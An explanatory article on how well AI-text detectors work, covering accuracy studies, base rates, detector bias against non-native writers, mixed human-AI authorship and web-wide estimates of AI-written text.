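A detector is usually a classifier trained on large numbers of human-written and AI-written texts. It gives each new text a score and labels it as AI if the score is above a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold means fewer human texts are wrongly flagged, but more AI text is missed. Some detectors, including GPTZero, also use how predictable the words are and how much that predictability varies through the text.

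Whether AI detectors work depends on the detector. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested four of them on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and on matching passages by four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The passages ranged from restaurant reviews to novels. In its worst genre, Pangram had a false positive rate of 0.75%, compared with 2.2% for Originality.ai and 2.4% for GPTZero. An older open detector based on the RoBERTa model flagged 31% to 78% of the human passages, depending on genre.

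These are best-case figures, because Jabarian and Imas chose the threshold that best separated the passages in each genre. Pangram's threshold ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1.0 for novels. A teacher who doesn't already know which essays are AI-written can't tune a detector this way. But Pangram also did well on medium and long passages at fixed thresholds, so its results don't depend entirely on the tuning.

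The research institute Epoch AI tested June 2026 versions of AI-text detectors, at their default settings, on writing from newer models. Its human texts were 495 passages from before 2022 by 99 established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote passages of similar length, either from a plain request or in imitation of one of these authors.

| Detector | Human passages flagged | AI passages missed, plain request | AI passages missed, imitation |
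|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 32 of 297 |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 | 1 of 297 | 53 of 297 |

Detectors can still recognize ordinary chatbot prose almost every time, even though some of its best-known signs have become less common. Imitations were harder to catch, especially in scientific writing, where each detector missed about a quarter or more of them. Epoch AI counted a text as missed if Pangram or GPTZero labeled it "Mixed". Counting that label as a detection would lower Pangram's miss rate from 10% to 6%.

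Disguising AI text also affects some detectors much more than others. When Russell and colleagues tested detection on o1-Pro articles altered to seem human, GPTZero detected 47% and Pangram 90%, while the majority of the five expert readers detected all of them. Jabarian and Imas found that a commercial disguising tool had little effect on Pangram but weakened the two main competing detectors.

Asking a general-purpose chatbot who wrote a text is much less reliable. In *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content*, Abbas (2025) gave GPT-4o a passage and two continuations, one by the human author and one by a model, and asked which was human. When GPT-4o had written the model continuation, it chose correctly 96% of the time for fiction but only 33% for podcast transcripts. A simple program that picked the continuation closer in style to the original passage got every podcast right. Because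 each pair included a human continuation, this test does not provide a false positive rate.

### The same detector with fewer AI texts

Even a good detector's flags can often be wrong when AI text is rare. Suppose a detector catches 95% of AI-written letters and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones. If 1,000 out of 10,000 letters are AI-written, it flags 950 of those and 90 of the human-written ones, so about 91% of its flags are correct. If only 100 of the 10,000 are AI-written, it flags 95 of those and 99 of the human-written ones, so about 49% of its flags are correct.

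The same formula puts the other signals on one scale.

| Signal | AI texts caught | Human texts flagged | Confidence if 10% are AI-written | Confidence if 1% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The invented tell | 30% | 10% | 25% | 3% |
| Inexperienced reader | 57% | 52% | 11% | 1% |
| One expert reader, on average | 87% | 5.6% | 63% | 14% |
| Originality.ai on plain requests | 99.7% | 3.8% | 74% | 21% |
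| The invented detector | 95% | 1% | 91% | 49% |
| Pangram, at a cautious estimate | 100% | 0.6% | 95% | 63% |

The last row uses 0.6% because finding no errors in 495 passages can't rule out a rate that high. The true rate may be far lower, but showing this would take thousands of human texts. Epoch AI's 495 passages also include five from each author, so they provide less information than 495 passages by different people would.

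Detector users rarely know what share of the texts they check is AI-written. A magazine that receives hundreds of chatbot stories a week can trust a flag more than a prize committee can when it checks a shortlist of authors with long publishing records.

### What a detector recognizes

Detectors seem to respond mainly to the house style rather than to whether a machine wrote the text. In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave two versions of Llama 3 8B the first sentence of each of 256 human-written passages and scored only the text the models added.

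| Average probability of human authorship | GPTZero | Pangram |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 96.7% | 98.8% |
| Post-trained model | 30.3% | 17.1% |

The detectors rated nearly all the text from the base version as human, even though a machine wrote both sets. The gap was similar for Alibaba's Qwen3 8B and for openings that a model had written.

This fits the evidence that post-training introduces much of the style. The way companies build detectors would also produce this result. Their customers want to catch chatbots, so the training examples presumably come mostly from chatbots, and a classifier trained on them probably learns little about base-model text. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) trained a detector on text from eight versions of OLMo 3 7B, including the base model. The detector classified new base-model text with 97.3% accuracy, and text from the versions trained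 with DPO or for extended reasoning with 100% accuracy. Base-model text is therefore measurably different from human writing, but post-trained text is easier to tell apart from human writing.

RLHF itself has a less consistent effect. Xu and Zubiaga's *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability* (March 2025) compared an early Llama model before post-training, after SFT and after RLHF. It measured detection as the chance that a detector scores a random AI text higher than a random human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

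| Task and detector | Base | After SFT | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests, Fast-DetectGPT | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| General requests, GPTZero | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Technical questions, Fast-DetectGPT | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Technical questions, GPTZero | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

Xu and Zubiaga conclude that RLHF tends to make text easier to detect, but this holds for only one of their two tasks. Each figure is based on 100 AI texts and 100 human ones and has a margin of error of roughly 0.04 to 0.08, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

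Length probably explains part of the rise on general requests, because both detectors did better on longer texts. When asked what soil suits a cactus, the base model gave one six-word sentence, the SFT version gave two sentences, and the RLHF version gave a paragraph that also covered watering and sunlight. The SFT version was also trained on answers from an OpenAI model, so it may have picked up model phrasing before RLHF began. The technical answers mixed prose with code, which GPTZero in particular may handle poorly.

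Further fine-tuning can remove most of what detectors respond to. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked chatbots for excerpts in the style of acclaimed authors. Pangram flagged 97% of the chatbots' excerpts as AI-written and none of those by trained human writers. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT separately on each author's complete works, Pangram flagged only 3% of its excerpts and GPTZero flagged none. The study used 2024 models and excerpts of at most 450 words, and detectors have changed since, but a detector classifying a text as human-written can't prove that a person wrote it.

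Detectors can also learn cues specific to their training texts. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) examined which linguistic features drove individual predictions. Its detector scored 97 out of 100 on a standard benchmark, but the paper concludes that many detectors depend on stylistic cues specific to one dataset. A school should therefore see how a detector performs on writing like its students' before relying on a benchmark score.

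### Text with two authors

Most tests use texts written entirely by a person or entirely by a model, but real writing is often a mix. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them access to a chatbot. Twenty-eight of the 55 generated less than 40% of their text with it, and some used it only for information or criticism.

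Error rates are ambiguous for texts that mix human and AI writing. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) distinguishes two ways to count a human text that a model has lightly edited. Suppose a detector flags 40 of 100 such texts. It has missed 60% of the cases if light editing counts as AI writing, but has a false positive rate of 40% if light editing counts as legitimate help. The right label depends on the rule the writer was supposed to follow, which no detector can determine from the text.

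Light editing can also change more than the writer intended. Abdulhai and colleagues had three models revise 86 student essays from 2021. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models shifted the essays' meaning further than the students' own revisions did, and all in much the same direction. One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons", and so America might not be ready for them. A model asked only to correct the grammar added that the country would be ready once it could introduce the cars efficiently.

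A highly accurate classifier can still leave real cases unresolved, as happened with the student statistics reports. The researchers used Biber's grammatical features to train a classifier to separate student reports from before ChatGPT, expert articles, and model-written academic prose. It correctly classified 99.5% of test texts from these three groups and mistook none of the older student reports for model writing. But most reports from 2024 and 2025 fell between the groups. Their introductions and discussions had moved furthest from the older student style, perhaps because students sought more help with those sections. A report halfway between student and model style might be half AI-written, fully AI-written and then revised, or written by a student who had read a lot of chatbot prose.

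### Estimates for many documents

A teacher can't do much with a report that is probably mixed, but a researcher estimating how much AI writing exists doesn't need to settle each case. Errors that would be serious for one student can be measured and subtracted across a large collection:

AI-written share = (flagged share − f) ÷ (c − f)

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study from August, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran an open version of Pangram on 490,000 English-language web pages archived between 2021 and 2026. It flagged about 1.07% of .com pages from before ChatGPT's release and 9.35% of those from early 2026. A few of the flagged pre-ChatGPT pages may have come from earlier text generators, but most were probably false positives.

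If the detector catches 95% of AI-written pages, the corrected share is (9.35 − 1.07) ÷ (95 − 1.07), or 8.8%. If it catches only 80%, the share is 10.5%, so uncertainty about the catch rate changes the estimate little. On .edu sites, however, the flagged share rose only from about 0.5% to 1.0%. About half of the flagged .edu pages may therefore be false positives, compared with about a tenth of the flagged .com pages, so a flag alone is weak evidence that the author of a .edu page used AI.

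Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship on 10% of pages across all domains in July 2026, and on more than a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. Their detector counts heavy AI editing as well as full AI authorship, so these figures are not estimates of how many pages were written entirely by AI.

Researchers can use word frequencies to estimate the share of AI-assisted text without a detector. Suppose "crucial" appeared in 5% of research abstracts before chatbots and in 12% afterwards. If people's own use of the word hasn't changed, models must have put it into at least 7% of abstracts. The true share of AI-assisted abstracts would be higher, since many would lack the word. The student study describes similar work by Kobak and colleagues, who tracked words in more than 15 million biomedical abstracts and found that the use of "crucial", "delves" and "showcasing"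 rose sharply in 2024.

Words can also become more common because a field's topics change. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* compared language-technology papers from 2020–2022 with papers from mid-2023 to 2024 and found that 13% of the roughly 72,000 words they shared had changed significantly in frequency. "Prompt" became more common because the field had started to study prompts. The rise of "utilize" relative to "use", and of "comprehensive" relative to "good", is harder to explain by topic. To check which changes models could have caused, the researchers had GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 older passages and looked for the same words in the results.

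### When people pick up the phrasing

Estimates from word frequencies depend on people's own writing staying the same. If people start using a phrase they picked up from chatbots, its frequency will rise even if AI use does not, and the phrase will become weaker evidence of AI writing. In the letters example, if the share of human-written letters with "not just X but Y" doubles from 10% to 20%, the officer's confidence that a letter containing it is AI-written falls from 25% to 14%.

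Tells have certainly spread. Bestvater and colleagues counted them on pages published after ChatGPT's release.

| Uses per 10,000 words | Early 2023 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 11.2 |
| Commas before the final "and" or "or" in a list | 34.0 | 55.5 |
| Typical AI words, such as "delve" and "pivotal" | 11.9 | 26.0 |
| "Not just X, it's Y" and similar contrasts | 0.9 | 2.4 |

These counts mix AI-written pages with human ones, so they can't show that people's writing has changed. AI-written pages alone could account for the growth in contrasts. If models wrote a third of the 2026 pages and people still used contrasts at the 2023 rate, the AI-written pages would need about 5.3 contrasts per 10,000 words to produce that growth, or six times the human rate. Several current models overuse contrasts by more than that.

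Studies of student and scientific writing have the same difficulty. In the statistics reports, "enhance" rose from 14 uses before ChatGPT to 122 after it, but students could have pasted the word from a chatbot or learned it from one. The study of language-technology papers suggests that researchers who read a lot of model text may adopt its style unconsciously, but it doesn't separate this from using a model to write.

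Speech is better evidence than writing of whether people have adopted the style themselves, since they usually choose their own words when they talk. Abdulhai and colleagues cite work by Yakura and colleagues, who report model-like phrasing in speech. But some speakers may be reading scripts that a chatbot helped write.

People can also move away from the style. The statistics study also describes a dataset of 4,820 reports by British psychology students, in which eight words associated with ChatGPT became much more common between 2023 and 2024 and then declined in 2025. Mak and Walasek, who collected the reports, suggest that students may have been hiding their AI use. Newer models may also have used the words less. A decline in such words is therefore poor evidence that people are using chatbots less.

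### Who is wrongly accused

False positives probably affect some groups of writers more than others. In the best-known study, *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023), seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL, an English proficiency exam. At that rate, if a tenth of essays were AI-written and the detectors caught all of them, only about 15% of the flagged essays would be AI-written. Most of the detectors relied on how predictable the words were, so they penalized people who wrote with a limited vocabulary.

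Later evidence suggests that developers can avoid this bias. In *Detecting ChatGPT-Generated Essays in a Large-Scale Writing Assessment* (2024), Jiang, Hao and colleagues trained detectors on a large sample of essays from the GRE, a graduate admissions exam. The detectors were almost perfectly accurate and showed minimal bias against non-native speakers. However, they were trained on the same kind of essay they were tested on, which may not be true of a commercial detector.

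The strongest recent results don't settle whether the style reliably identifies AI text. Epoch AI's human texts came from established authors, and Russell and colleagues used edited American journalism. A false positive rate near zero on those texts may not hold for a student writing in a second language under exam conditions.

False positive rates also vary by genre. In Epoch AI's test, 16 of Originality.ai's 19 false positives were in fiction, where it flagged about 10% of the human passages. A novelist whose publisher used that detector would face roughly ten times a blogger's or scientist's risk of being wrongly flagged.

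Professional writers with a polished style also risk being falsely flagged. In NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026), Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter who has written nonfiction for more than 20 years, describes sending a sample to a prospective client, who replied that several detectors had flagged it. McGraw says she wrote all of it herself. Agreement between detectors is not necessarily strong confirmation, because detectors trained on similar texts can make the same mistakes.

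Even a low false positive rate produces many false accusations when an institution checks everything. Jabarian and Imas propose that institutions first choose the highest false positive rate they can accept, then set the detector's threshold to stay below it. At their strictest limit of 0.5%, a university that checked 100,000 human-written essays could flag 500 of them. If errors were independent, a student who submitted 40 honest essays during a degree would have a 33% chance of at least one false flag at a 1% rate. But errors probably depend on a student's writing style, so most students would never be flagged and a few would be flagged repeatedly.

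In October 2026, the writer Vauhini Vara accused the winner of the Caine Prize, an award for African short stories, of generating the winning story with a language model. In response, Emily (2026) asks in the newsletter article *Pangram is not an oracle* what a detector's overall accuracy shows about a single text. Even if a detector made no errors in a test on established American and British writers, that would be weak evidence about this story, because its author may write in a variety of English that the test barely covered.

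### From a signal to a decision

Word frequencies and corrected detector counts can support an estimate of how much AI text a large collection contains. Pew's estimate for the web would still hold despite thousands of individual errors, as long as the error rate stays roughly constant. These methods provide no useful evidence about any one author, even one who publishes in a field where AI use is common.

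A single telltale phrase is weak evidence that AI wrote a text, because no phrase in ordinary English is rare enough in human writing to identify a chatbot. Someone who notices "underscores the complexity of" in a report might reasonably read the next paragraph more carefully.

A flag from an expert reader or a good detector is a sound reason to look closer. For a long text in a genre the detector handles well, a flag from Pangram may make AI involvement very likely. But it can't show whether a chatbot wrote the essay or heavily edited a student's own work, and many schools treat those differently.

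An accusation needs evidence other than style. Suppose a flag has raised the officer's confidence to 49%, and the letter also cites a council report that doesn't exist. If invented sources are ten times as common in AI-written letters as in human ones, regardless of style, the officer's confidence rises to about 91%. A prompt left in the text is far stronger evidence than any count of tricolons. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention a published fantasy novel that still contained the author's request for a chatbot to imitate another writer.

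Where such evidence is missing, a teacher can ask the student to explain the argument or write a short passage in class. Both give information that doesn't depend on the style of the original text, though neither is a perfect test, since a nervous student may explain honest work badly.
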